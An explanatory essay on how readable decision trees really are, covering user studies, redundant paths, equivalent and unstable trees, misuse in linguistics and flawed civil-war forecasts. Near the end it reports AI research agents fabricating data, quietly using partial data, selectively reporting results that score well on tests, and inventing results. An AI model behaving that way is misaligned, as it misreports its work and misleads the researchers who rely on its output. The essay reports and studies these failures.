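If fewer leaves make a tree easier to read, the easiest tree has one question. Schaaf and colleagues produced such a tree while developing a way to train neural networks so that small trees can imitate them. The tree classified mushrooms as poisonous or edible, in a dataset with 8,124 mushrooms and 22 features, and its only question was whether the mushroom had no odour. The network it imitated was reasonably good, with an area under the curve of 0.88.

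Anyone can understand this tree in seconds, but Schaaf and colleagues thought it contained too little information for meaningful conclusions about the network. They preferred a larger tree for the same data, which needed about six questions on average to classify a mushroom, because it showed how features combine. They didn't test this judgement on users.

The judgement is still sensible, because a very small tree contains few claims for an expert to check. A tree with one question has only two leaves, so it must treat every odourless mushroom alike. A mushroom expert who knows of a deadly species with no smell could see that the tree is incomplete, but would find nothing in it about the features that separate that species from the harmless ones.

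The best size for a tree therefore depends on the reader and the purpose. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) tried to find it by experiment in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*. They used trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. More rules gave the learners more knowledge but could also overload them. The team found that comprehension was related to the tree's characteristics, and built a second model to predict how well people would understand a given tree.

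They then used these predictions to choose trees for a different condition, Crohn's disease, and report that people understood and classified the cases significantly better. This approach is more promising than counting leaves because it is based on how people performed, and it also worked for a second disease. But it selects trees by how well people learn to apply them, and people can learn to apply a bad tree well.

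### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees to neural networks that had learned to play video games by trial and error. The tree for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man scored almost the same as the network it imitated. The researchers then asked 50 people to work out which move the tree would make in four situations, and to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5.

Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but their experiment supports this only weakly. They present the answers in charts without stating an overall accuracy, and they tested no other kind of model for comparison. The four questions also give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree on which they say they based the questions splits first on feature 13. Participants could not have got past the root of that tree with the values given, so either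 they saw a different tree or they had to guess.

A deeper problem is that the features have no names. They are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the picture on the screen, so a node tests whether, for example, feature 13 is at most 0.81. A reader can follow that test to the next node without knowing whether the tree is making Ms. Pac-Man avoid a ghost or chase fruit. Such a tree is simulatable if it is small enough, but a Ms. Pac-Man champion could not use knowledge of the game to check it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this lack of meaning and hope to fix it.

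The team had a better tree for the purpose, from a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Its features are physical quantities such as height and falling speed, and one path fires the main engine when the craft is falling too fast, a rule any pilot could assess. But the team restricted the human study to Ms. Pac-Man. They also cut their printed trees to three levels for legibility, while the scores came from the full trees, so anyone studying the printed version would see only the top of the model that had performed so well.

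### Who took part

Almost none of this work tested domain experts judging a model in their own field, the readers who matter most for the question of deference. The studies of Huysmans, Piltaver, Confalonieri, Jin, Sivaprasad and Qian don't identify any participant as such an expert. The 19 experts in the animal survey were experts in data mining, so they knew about decision trees rather than the subject. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out domain experts and chose tasks that needed only common sense. Confalonieri and colleagues recorded familiarity with trees but not profession, so the friends they recruited may have included a doctor or a banker.

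Domain experts would probably avoid some of the mistakes. A cardiologist wouldn't mix up two kinds of cholesterol, as the online participants in Sivaprasad and colleagues' study did. But those participants were also confused when an explanation contradicted their beliefs about heart disease, and experts have far more beliefs that a tree could contradict.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to read a tree correctly, though. Everyone in the animal survey knew that most birds fly, but the students got about a third of the discover questions wrong, and the data mining experts got about a ninth wrong. A geologist or a doctor with little practice in reading trees may do about as well as those students. Schaaf and colleagues proposed user studies that would include domain experts, and Piltaver's team wanted their results confirmed in fields such as medicine and bank lending, where many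 of the questions would be about numbers instead of animal traits.

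## One rule, many trees: why the drawing can mislead

The rule "yes if A or B" can be drawn as two different trees. One has the question about A at its root. If A is true, the answer is yes, and if A is false, the next question is about B. The other tree starts with B and moves on to A only if B is false. The two trees give the same answer in every case, but anyone who takes the root for the most important question, as some people did in the study by Bell and colleagues, will draw opposite conclusions from them.

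The infection tree follows a rule of this kind. It predicts survival if the patient has normal oxygen or is 70 or younger. Its root tests oxygen, but a tree with age at the root could make all the same predictions.

Importance scores don't necessarily help. A common one, Gini importance, adds up how much each question lowers the impurity, weighted by the share of cases that reach it. Suppose A and B are each true half the time, independently of each other. Three-quarters of cases are then a yes, so the starting impurity is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. In the A-first tree, the A question lowers it by 0.125 and the B question removes the remaining 0.25. B therefore scores twice as high as A, and in the B-first tree the scores are reversed.

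McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, make this point with the rule "A and B", and then with a rule that requires all ten of its conditions. They added two irrelevant variables and grew three trees that make identical predictions. The variables' scores varied widely from tree to tree, and one of the ten necessary conditions scored almost as low as the irrelevant variables. Some other measures avoid the problem because they depend only on the predictions. For example, an analyst can shuffle one variable among the cases and see how much worse the predictions get.

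### Facts on the path that make no difference

Now suppose A is false and B is true. The path through the A-first tree lists both facts, although B alone settles the answer.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found the same thing in a tree for a well-known teaching example, predicting from the weather whether people will play tennis. The tree tests humidity first and the general outlook second. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both conditions, but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, humid or not. A reader could easily think the humidity counted in favour of playing. Similarly, the path for the 64-year-old woman lists her low oxygen among the reasons for predicting that she will survive.

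A program can remove such conditions by testing them one at a time. For the woman, it first ignores the low oxygen and checks whether she could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. She can't, because the only leaf that predicts death requires an age over 70, so the program removes the oxygen condition. It then ignores her age as well. She could now reach the leaf that predicts death, so the program keeps the age condition, and the shortened reason is that she is 70 or younger.

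But this reason explains only the verdict. In the hospital's records, 4 of the 15 younger patients with low oxygen died (27%), compared with 5 of the 50 patients with normal oxygen (10%). Her oxygen level therefore affects her estimated risk, so a doctor who decides by risk should keep the whole path.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) measured how common redundant conditions are in trees grown from 67 public data sets. The trees came from two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, the second of which is meant to produce readable trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition. These paths covered about 20% and 38% of the possible combinations of inputs, respectively. The share of real cases that follow these paths could be higher or lower,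 since some combinations are common and others never occur.

They also list 24 published trees, many of them from textbooks, that each have at least one redundant path. In the first figure of the book that introduced CART, two of the four paths are redundant. The list isn't a random sample, but many of these trees were published as illustrations, which is a little awkward for the method's reputation.

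Paths in deep trees can contain many redundant tests. In one tree for thyroid disease, a path of 40 tests came down to five or six features. Part of that reduction probably comes from tests that repeat a feature with a different cut-off. Removing the redundant tests took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

A short reason may also be one of many. A ten-test path in another tree can be shortened in 39 ways, each leaving two to four features, and the version the program returns depends on the order in which it tests the conditions. Finding the shortest version is NP-hard. Someone who sees only one version may wrongly think that the other facts on the path were irrelevant to the case.

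Better software for growing trees can't fully solve the problem. Suppose the rule is "yes if any of ten conditions holds". Each "no" leads to another question, whatever the order of the questions. If only the last condition holds, the path has ten tests and nine of them are redundant. Izza and colleagues prove that every correct tree for such a rule has a path like this, however many conditions there are.

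They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people shouldn't call decision trees interpretable. This seems too strong for very small trees like the infection tree, where an attentive reader can see that younger patients survive on both branches. The conclusion is more convincing for a tree with 20 or 30 leaves, where the branches to compare may be far apart.

Shortened reasons could also help experts find mistakes, because they are stronger claims. "She will survive because she is 64" means that the tree would predict survival for anyone that age, however low their oxygen. A doctor is more likely to object to that than to the full path. Kopec, the chess master who tested Shapiro's rules, likewise preferred the printout without the tests that hadn't affected the result.

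### One formula for every version of a tree

McTavish and colleagues call two trees predictively equivalent if both make the same prediction in every possible case. They address the problem of misleading drawings by turning each tree into a formula that doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

The program writes down the path to each "yes" leaf and joins the paths with "or". The A-first tree gives "A, or (not A and B)". The "not A" is unnecessary because the answer is already "yes" whenever A is true, so the formula simplifies to "A or B". The B-first tree gives "B, or (not B and A)", which also simplifies to "A or B". The program does the same for the "no" leaves, using a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas.

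The shortest formula can leave out a valid reason. For example, a tree might ask about A, then about B if A is true or about C if A is false. Its shortest formula is "(A and B) or (not A and C)". Anyone with both B and C gets a yes whatever A is, but the formula omits "B and C" because the other two reasons already cover those people. The program can also produce a longer formula that lists every valid reason.

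The formula is useful when information is missing. If B is true and nobody has measured A, a person following the A-first tree can't get past the root, although the answer is yes either way. McTavish and colleagues tested this with small CART trees on four data sets, deleting each value with probability one half. The formula gave an answer for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did.

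The order of the questions still matters when the answers cost money. If A requires a scan and B only a thermometer, it makes sense to ask about B first. McTavish and colleagues gave each feature a random cost and trained a program to choose which one to buy next. The average cost fell on all four data sets, and the predictions stayed the same.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) replied in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the method can be extremely slow. They describe a family of trees in which the number of separate reasons for a "yes" doubles with every two features added, so a tree with 41 features and 62 leaves has more than a million reasons. They also point out that some rules have two equally short formulas, so two equivalent trees could get different formulas. The original method avoids this by requiring the program to make the same choices every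 time, which they say is hard to guarantee in practice.

They show that a computer can answer the same questions quickly without the formula. A simple way to compare two trees is to pair every leaf of one with every leaf of the other. If some case could reach both leaves in a pair and the two leaves give different predictions, the trees aren't equivalent. Two trees with 62 leaves each have only 3,844 pairs to check.

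The criticism is valid for large trees, but it matters less for the trees that people are likely to read. The trees in the missing-data test were at most three questions deep, so none had more than seven questions, and a formula that short is easy to compute.

It is less clear whether people would understand the formula better than the tree. The formula is close to a list of rules, and the students in Allahyari and Lavesson's study found trees easier than rules. Some kinds of explanation also take more computation for a set of if-then rules than for a decision tree, according to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025).

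### Small changes in the data, large changes in the tree

Equivalent trees differ only in form. Trees grown from nearly the same records can also differ in what they predict.

Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." But in the same article he reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data.

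A version of the infection example shows how this can happen. In this version, the program can choose either the oxygen question or a question about the white-cell count for the root. The white-cell question also divides the 100 patients into two groups of 50, with 34 deaths among those with a high count and 6 among the others. The program chooses the oxygen question because it lowers the impurity to 0.300, compared with 0.323 for the white-cell question. If we remove three patients who died with low oxygen and a normal white-cell count, the figures become 0.303 for the oxygen question and 0.282 for the white-cell question, so the white-cell question becomes the root. The program then has two different groups to split, and every question further down may change as well.

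Patients removed at random would rarely be exactly those three. But a real program compares hundreds of candidate questions at every node, and many are nearly tied.

Two trees can have the same error rate and still disagree about many people. If each is wrong about a different 10% of patients, they disagree about 20%. For those patients, the prediction depends on which records the program happened to have.

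Breiman's example of an A+ tree comes from a study of criminal trial delays he did in Colorado in the late 1970s. He explained a large tree to the state's assembled judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer than elsewhere. Breiman didn't comment on it, but as he left he overheard a judge tell a colleague, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

The judge had read the drawing correctly and taken it as proof of something they already believed. But District N could have had harder cases or fewer staff, and a tree grown from slightly different records might not have singled it out. Breiman told the story to show that trees are easy to understand, but it is at least as good an example of how readily people accept them.

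His A+ for interpretability is fair if it means that a person can read the tree in front of them, but the data may support other trees too. For prediction, he gave single trees a B and random forests an A+, though he gave forests an F for interpretability. Forests predict better partly because averaging many unstable trees cancels out much of the instability. On one set of breast cancer data, the error was 5.9% with a single tree and 2.9% with a forest.

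### Thousands of nearly equal trees

Breiman called this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Researchers now call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. In symbols, it contains every model *f* for which

score(*f*) ≤ score(best model) + *ε*,

where a lower score is better and *ε* is the margin that counts as "nearly as good".

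McTavish and colleagues scored trees by their error on the training data plus 0.01 for each leaf, and set *ε* to 0.02. If the best tree had four leaves and an error of 30%, its score would be 0.34, and every tree scoring up to 0.36 would be in the set. A tree with three leaves and an error of 33% would score exactly 0.36, so it would be included.

They counted the trees in four such sets, allowing at most three questions on any path. The figures are averages over five versions of each data set:

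| What the trees predict | Trees in the set | Trees with different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Whether a breast tumour is malignant | 24,052 | 4,657 |
| Whether a wine is of high quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Whether someone will accept a coupon | 666 | 55 |

Most of the trees are duplicates with the same questions in a different order or a pointless extra question. Anyone who uses the whole set to judge which variables are important will therefore count a rule many times if many trees can express it. Even without the duplicates, more than 2,000 different small trees predict arrests about equally well on the training data.

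An ordinary program returns only one of these trees. If domain experts could see the whole set, they could use their knowledge of the subject to help choose. A doctor could reject trees that need a slow or unreliable test, or that classify patients with an obvious danger sign as healthy. Experts could also check which people the trees disagree about and treat those predictions with more caution.

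They would need help from software, because reading 2,135 trees at one tree a minute would take about 36 hours. They might also choose whichever tree confirms what they already think. If Colorado's judges had been offered a thousand equally accurate trees, they might well have picked one that included District N.

Choosing a tree from the set would also leave the data unchecked. Every tree comes from the same records, so if the hospital recorded deaths wrongly or left out the sickest patients, all the trees will share the error. The trees for released prisoners all predict arrests, which aren't the same as crimes, whichever tree the experts choose. A tree's being in the set also doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. The experts would still need external validation, and they might feel less need for it after choosing the tree themselves.

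### Searching for the best small tree

A program has to find the best tree before it can identify which others are nearly as good. Ordinary programs don't search for the best tree, because they choose one question at a time. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard.

The number of possible trees grows rapidly with depth. A tree three questions deep has up to seven nodes. With 50 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 50⁷ ways to fill them, or about 780 billion. A fourth level raises the maximum to 15 nodes, which can be filled in about 3 × 10²⁵ ways.

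Exact search avoids most of this work because the two sides of a tree don't affect each other. Once the program fixes the root, it can find the best left side and the best right side separately and add up their scores. For the three-level tree, it tries 50 roots, 50 questions on each of the two sides of each root, and 50 more in each of the two groups below each of those questions. That comes to 50 × 2 × 50 × 2 × 50 = 500,000 trials instead of 780 billion.

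The program can skip many of these too. If splitting on A and then B leads to the same group of patients as splitting on B and then A, it stores the answer and reuses it. It also leaves a group unsplit when no split could improve the score. With 1,000 records and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf worsens the score as much as ten errors, so a group with only eight errors isn't worth splitting. The program also rules out a root as soon as one side alone scores worse than the best complete tree found so far.

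The amount of computation still multiplies by about 100 with each extra level in this example, so the method suits shallow trees. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, write that recent advances have made the problem tractable for trees of limited depth on data sets of moderate size. Most of these programs also need a fixed list of cut-offs in advance, so the "best" tree is the best one that can be built from that list.

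Exact search is an improvement for readers. Rokach and Maimon pointed out that ordinary programs miss pairs of questions that are useful only in combination, and an exact search can find them. Upadhya and Cohen report that trees found this way tend to be simpler and to predict new cases better. McTavish and colleagues add that a well-optimized single tree can come close to the accuracy of an ensemble, which weakens the usual argument for giving up readability.

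Even the best tree has the same two weaknesses as the others. In the optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant conditions. One of these paths tested five features when two were enough. The best tree is also only slightly better than thousands of others on the same records, and another tree may become the best if a few of those records change.

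### Trees with richer questions

Another way to make trees smaller is to allow more complex questions. Suppose a body temperature below 35°C or above 40°C is dangerous. An ordinary tree needs two questions to check this, and any further questions for the patients in danger have to be repeated on two branches. This is the "A or B" problem again, with A and B about the same measurement.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) solves this problem by putting a curve, called a shape function, at each node. The curve assigns a number to every value of one feature. A case goes left if the number is zero or less and right otherwise. A single node can therefore separate temperatures between 35 and 40 from all others. In an invented data set, two such nodes replaced six ordinary questions, and the longest path fell from four questions to two.

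They prove that the saving in nodes has no upper limit. If the correct answer switches back and forth between yes and no as a measurement rises, an ordinary tree needs more questions for every switch, while one curve can handle them all. But a person would still have to read that curve, and if it crossed zero 20 times, counting it as one question would understate how hard it is to read.

*Literati* deals with this by counting the crossings. An ordinary question such as "older than 70?" has one, and the temperature question has two. The program searches for the tree with the lowest total of

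errors + *λ* × (number of questions) + *α* × (number of crossings),

where *λ* and *α* are penalties that the user sets. The user can also cap the crossings at any one node, to keep each question readable. Upadhya and Cohen report that it was more accurate than other leading tree programs across 24 data sets, on both the training data and new cases.

They argue that the questions remain easy to understand because anyone can look at the curve. This is plausible for one or two crossings, and a doctor may even prefer it, since doctors already think in terms of normal ranges. A graph also shows everything the node does with a measurement in one place, so a specialist could notice that the tree treats people aged 52 to 55 as a separate group and ask why. In an ordinary tree, the cut-offs at 52 and 55 might be several levels apart.

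More crossings give the reader more cut-offs to judge at each node, and some may come from noise. The 2025 method can also use curves based on two features at once, which appear as a coloured map instead of a line. A doctor would then have to judge whether the border between two regions makes sense, which is much harder than judging a single cut-off. Upadhya and Cohen give evidence on the accuracy and size of these trees, but how well people read them remains to be tested.

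Richer questions don't always make the whole tree smaller. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) let each question divide a measurement into several ranges, with a branch for each. On 21 data sets, their trees had the best average accuracy among single trees of limited depth, but also the most leaves. A tree four questions deep can have up to 81 leaves if every question has three branches, compared with 16 for an ordinary two-branch tree.

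Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method where short paths matter more than a small tree. The method would suit a doctor, who answers at most four questions per patient, better than someone who must approve the whole tree, since people in the animal survey rated trees with more leaves harder to understand.

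## Linguistics and civil-war research: scholars who adopted tree methods

Linguists and political scientists now use decision trees and random forests in their own research. They choose the data and run the programs themselves, so they have no outside model builder to defer to. But they rely on software that others wrote, and scholars in both fields have found serious problems in how their colleagues use it.

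### Trees in corpus linguistics

Corpus linguists study language through large collections of real speech and writing. They might ask, for example, why people sometimes say "the cat bit off the bird's head" and sometimes "the cat bit the bird's head off". Gries (2020) reports in *On classification trees and random forests in corpus linguistics* that a growing number of linguists answer such questions with decision trees and random forests instead of regression. One decent reason is that regression is unstable on corpus data, because a few words are very common, most are rare, and many of the possible influences on a speaker's choice are correlated. Linguists also tend to think that a drawing of a tree is more intuitive than a table of regression coefficients.

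Gries doubts that last point. A regression can express the effect of the object's length on the position of "off" in one number. His example tree splits on length three times, at 4.5 syllables at the root and at 1.5 and 9.5 syllables further down, so the reader has to piece the effect together. In a larger tree that Gries co-published, one node applies only if the recipient is animate and at most five words long, and the thing given is two or three words long and not concrete. He invites readers to describe that node less awkwardly than he can.

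### Two features that matter only together

His main objection is that trees can miss two features that are useful only in combination, the weakness that Rokach and Maimon described. A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences with "bite off", and the position of "off" follows a strict rule:

| | Short object | Long object |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 25 sentences, "off" after the object | 25 sentences, "off" before the object |
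| Written | 25 sentences, "off" before the object | 25 sentences, "off" after the object |

"Off" comes first in 50 of the 100 sentences, so the Gini impurity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting the sentences by whether they are spoken gives two groups of 50, with "off" first in 25 of each, so the impurity is still 0.5. Splitting by the length of the object gives the same result. A tree that used both splits, in either order, would be right every time, but the impurity gives the program no basis for choosing either as the first split.

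The program may choose an irrelevant question over these two. Suppose half the sentences happen to date from the first half of the month, and "off" comes first in 27 of those and 23 of the rest. Splitting on the date lowers the impurity to 2 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.4968. The improvement is tiny, but the other two questions offer none, so the program puts the date at the root. If the program requires a larger improvement before it will split, it stops at once and finds no pattern.

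Gries built a less extreme dataset with 20 cases and three features. The first feature alone predicts the outcome correctly in 70% of cases, the second in 60% and the third in 50%. The second and third together determine the outcome completely, which makes the first unnecessary. He then ran several widely used tree programs with their default settings. One split on the first feature and then the third, and was right in 75% of cases. Another used only the first feature and got 70%. A third, which splits only when a statistical test finds a significant relationship, made no split and got 50%.

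Twenty cases is very few, so Gries made the dataset ten times larger. The trees were now right in every case, but all of them still had the first feature at the root. Pruning the trees from the first two programs lowered their accuracy to 85% and left that feature at the root. Nothing in such a drawing is false, but a linguist who assumes the root is the most important question would base a theory on the one feature that doesn't matter.

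### Using a tree as a picture of a forest

Random forests performed better. The standard program correctly predicted 90% of the cases in the small dataset and all of those in the large one, and it ranked the first feature as least important. Its usual summaries still didn't show that the other two features work as a pair.

A forest also can't be read the way a single tree can, so some linguists report a forest's results but illustrate them with one tree grown on the same data. In Gries's example that tree would be badly misleading, because it starts with the feature that the forest ranks last. A colleague who carefully studied the tree would be checking a different model from the one that produced the results.

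Gries suggests several remedies. One is to find the tree in the forest that best represents the others, and to repeat this with several forests because the choice depends partly on chance. Another is to plot the forest's average prediction for each value of a feature, weighting each combination of the other features by how common it is in the data. A third is to fit a regression to the forest's predictions and interpret the regression.

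The simplest remedy is to give the program a combined feature with one value for each pairing of the second and third features' values. Every tree then used only the combined feature and made no errors. This works very well when the researcher already suspects the right pair. But 30 features make 435 pairs, and adding them all brings back the problem that critics found in AID, that a wide search finds false patterns. A combined feature with four unordered values also allows seven different splits instead of one, so a program biased towards features with more possible splits will favour it.

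Gries says his dataset isn't typical of linguistics, and he doesn't count how many published studies have gone wrong this way. More worryingly, he writes that most studies with trees either report no settings or use the defaults, and that many don't mention validation or pruning. The help page for one popular forest program described it as experimental and for expert users only, a warning he says most scholars ignore. He also thinks many researchers use trees because they don't know how to handle regression. These are one specialist's impressions, but they resemble what Strobl said about biased programs. If he is right, trees appeal to some scholars partly because they seem to require less statistical knowledge, and those scholars are the least likely to notice a bad tree.

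### Forecasting civil war

In political science, the argument was about a random forest's test results. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues set out to predict when civil wars begin. The usual tool was logistic regression, an equation that turns facts such as a country's income and population into a probability. Their dataset had 7,140 entries, one per country per year, and a war began in about 1.6% of them.

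Their forest of 1,000 trees had an area under the curve of 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for three established regressions. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random entry in which a war began than to a random entry in which none did. The team also reported that, in a test on African countries after 2000, the forest predicted nine of twenty new wars and the regressions predicted none. Other scholars soon cited the result.

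The team later described forests as fairly easy to interpret compared with some other machine learning methods. But an expert on civil wars couldn't read 1,000 trees and object to one of them, so trust in the forest depended on whether the tests were sound.

Two groups of political scientists independently found problems with the original study's results. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, a comment on that study, Wang (2018) noticed that one of the published curves enclosed an area of 0.97, although the text gave 0.91. The team had drawn the curve by testing the forest on the same data they had used to train it. When Wang redrew the plots correctly, the forest missed a substantial number of wars that it had seemed to predict. Its average predicted risk was 33.6%, about twenty times the true rate. But the figure of 0.91 held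 up, and Wang still considered the forest a dramatic improvement over logistic regression.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, found a worse error in the code for the African test. The code randomly drew 737 of the forest's predictions for the old data and matched them with 737 African entries, so the "forecast" for a country in 2012 could be the estimate for some other country in 1960.

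They also trained the forest on the years up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000, using a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure depends on what share of wars a model predicts and what share of its warnings are right. The forest scored 0.43 on its own training data and 0.07 on the later years. Random guessing would score roughly the share of entries in which a war begins, so 0.07 is better than guessing, but by much less than 0.43 suggests.

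Their experiments with random numbers show how a routine step can inflate such scores. They made 2,000 cases with 90 features, none related to the outcome, which occurred in 5% of cases. The true score of any model on these data is 0.05. Researchers with rare outcomes often discard most of the ordinary cases so that the program trains on about equal numbers of both outcomes. If they do this before setting the test cases aside, the test cases will be balanced too, and a model with no predictive ability will score about 0.5, ten times too high.

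Neunhoeffer and Sternberg add that the problems were very hard to find from the article alone, and became apparent only when they read it alongside the code. Gill (2018), the journal's editor, writes in *Adventures in Replication* that its staff had already run the analysis in-house and not discovered the errors. Heuberger (2018), in *Insufficiencies in Data Material*, then checked the code line by line for the journal and confirmed that the African test did not use new data. The output file also listed 21 new wars, while the published table listed 19, and it had no country names to match them by.

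### What remained after correction

The original team replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018). They admitted that the plots were faulty and explained that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the African test and later lost parts of the originals. They had rebuilt the test, got similar results, and stood by their findings. They also objected to dividing the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. That is a fair objection to one test, although a forecasting model does have to work when conditions change.

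For support, they pointed to Wang's reanalysis and to a 2017 paper by Colaresi and Mahmood that also favoured forests. Each had a fault of its own. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, searched for studies that predict civil war and found 12 that had tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

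In three of the four, including Muchlinski's and Wang's, the researchers mishandled missing values. Many countries have no income figure for some years, so a program estimates it from the rest of the table. If it does this before the researchers set the test years aside, information from those years gets into the training data. If the program also uses the record of whether a war began, the estimated income may even partly reflect the outcome the model is meant to predict.

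With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies, and in Wang's their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The large advantage of forests that had made the paper famous was gone. Wang had found one mistake in the forest and missed another, and the studies that seemed to confirm each other shared the same kind of fault. The team's criticism of the regressions may still be right, since those models were built to explain past wars and may well forecast poorly.

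Political scientists found the first errors, and one of the four original authors worked in a computer science department, so this was not simply a case of outsiders correcting naive political scientists. Everyone who found a mistake did so by going through public code and data, which few journal readers ever do.

### Data leakage in other fields

The civil-war errors are cases of data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. These papers use many kinds of model besides trees. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 41 reviews across 30 fields. One review found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, and another found them in 39 of 50 radiology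 papers.

The total doesn't measure what share of all research is affected, because it depends on where people have looked. It is probably far too low, since most of the reviews checked only the text of the papers, and errors are often in the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a likely "vast underestimate". Most of the affected fields are medical, which they suspect is because medical researchers check each other's work more.

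They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. A small decision tree would reveal only one of the groups to its reader:

| Problem | Example | Visible in a small tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data aren't properly separate | Researchers choose the features using all the records, or the same record appears in both sets | No |
| The model uses a feature it shouldn't have | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it | Yes, if the tree asks about it |
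| The test cases differ from those the claim is about | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose | No |

The middle row is a point in favour of trees. A doctor who saw a question about blood-pressure drugs at the root would object immediately, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject. In a forest, the same question would be spread across hundreds of trees, though a ranking of the features might expose it.

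Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a form with 21 questions about how they avoided leakage. They think the form would have caught the errors in all four civil-war papers. They concede that filling it in and judging the answers takes some expertise in machine learning, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code. They say leakage can arise when domain experts don't know the methods, or when experts in the methods don't know the domain.

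An expert can still expose leakage in an unreadable model by checking its predictions. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes how a microbiologist found hundreds of errors in a machine-learning paper on the functions of enzymes. Of the supposedly new results, 135 were already in a public database of proteins. The model had also attributed to *E. coli* an enzyme for making a substance that the bacterium doesn't make. The errors were found only because someone with her expertise happened to read the paper, and she then had great difficulty getting her rebuttal published.

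### When AI writes the analysis

Researchers are now handing whole analyses to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. They may see only a finished report, whereas linguists who grow a tree with the default settings have at least chosen the data and the program.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. They invented a task with sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Neither system looked at the test data while training its models, but both occasionally made up their own data or used only part of the data they had, without saying so in the paper. Both also looked at the test results when choosing which experiments to report, and favoured those that did well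 on the test even when their other results were weak. This selective reporting inflates the published score much as leakage does.

The team then had a language model look for such flaws. It classified 51% of cases correctly, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. A human reviewer might do better or worse, but one with only the paper would also lack the evidence in the logs and code.

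An early trial of an agent on the kind of text linguists study also went badly. *VIDEE* (2025) reports ten sessions in which Claude Code, running an older model, analysed 2,000 news articles. The researchers found that it invented results and made poor analytical decisions.

Newer agents seem much better at the calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the same survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of research teams that had earlier studied the same question with the same data. Telling the agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

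When a user told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. It had mostly dropped the rule for deciding when the evidence counts as support. The user is partly responsible, but a colleague would have to see all the estimates, not only the conclusion, to tell that they didn't justify it. Claude Code had many estimates to choose from, since without that instruction it produced about 53 per run, compared with 16 for a typical human team.

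Agents do have one advantage over human analysts such as political scientists, because they can start again with no memory of the first results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses this to detect whether an agent chose its analysis because of the results it saw. The method resets the agent, gives it resampled versions of the data and records which analysis it chooses each time. If the results influenced the choice, the method corrects the reported p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could have produced a result.

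## A COVID-19 death-risk tree: easy to read and disputed by other hospitals

*An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, published by Yan and colleagues in May 2020, presents a decision tree with only three questions for predicting which hospital patients would die of COVID-19. Like the civil-war researchers, the Wuhan team made its data and code public. Within a year, researchers in Europe, Asia and the United States had tried the tree on other patients. It still predicted most of the deaths, but it also predicted death for a great many people who went home.

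### Three blood tests

Each question is about a blood test. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells. C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and the tree uses a high-sensitivity test for it. Lymphocytes are white blood cells that help fight viruses, and their share of all white cells often falls in severe COVID-19.

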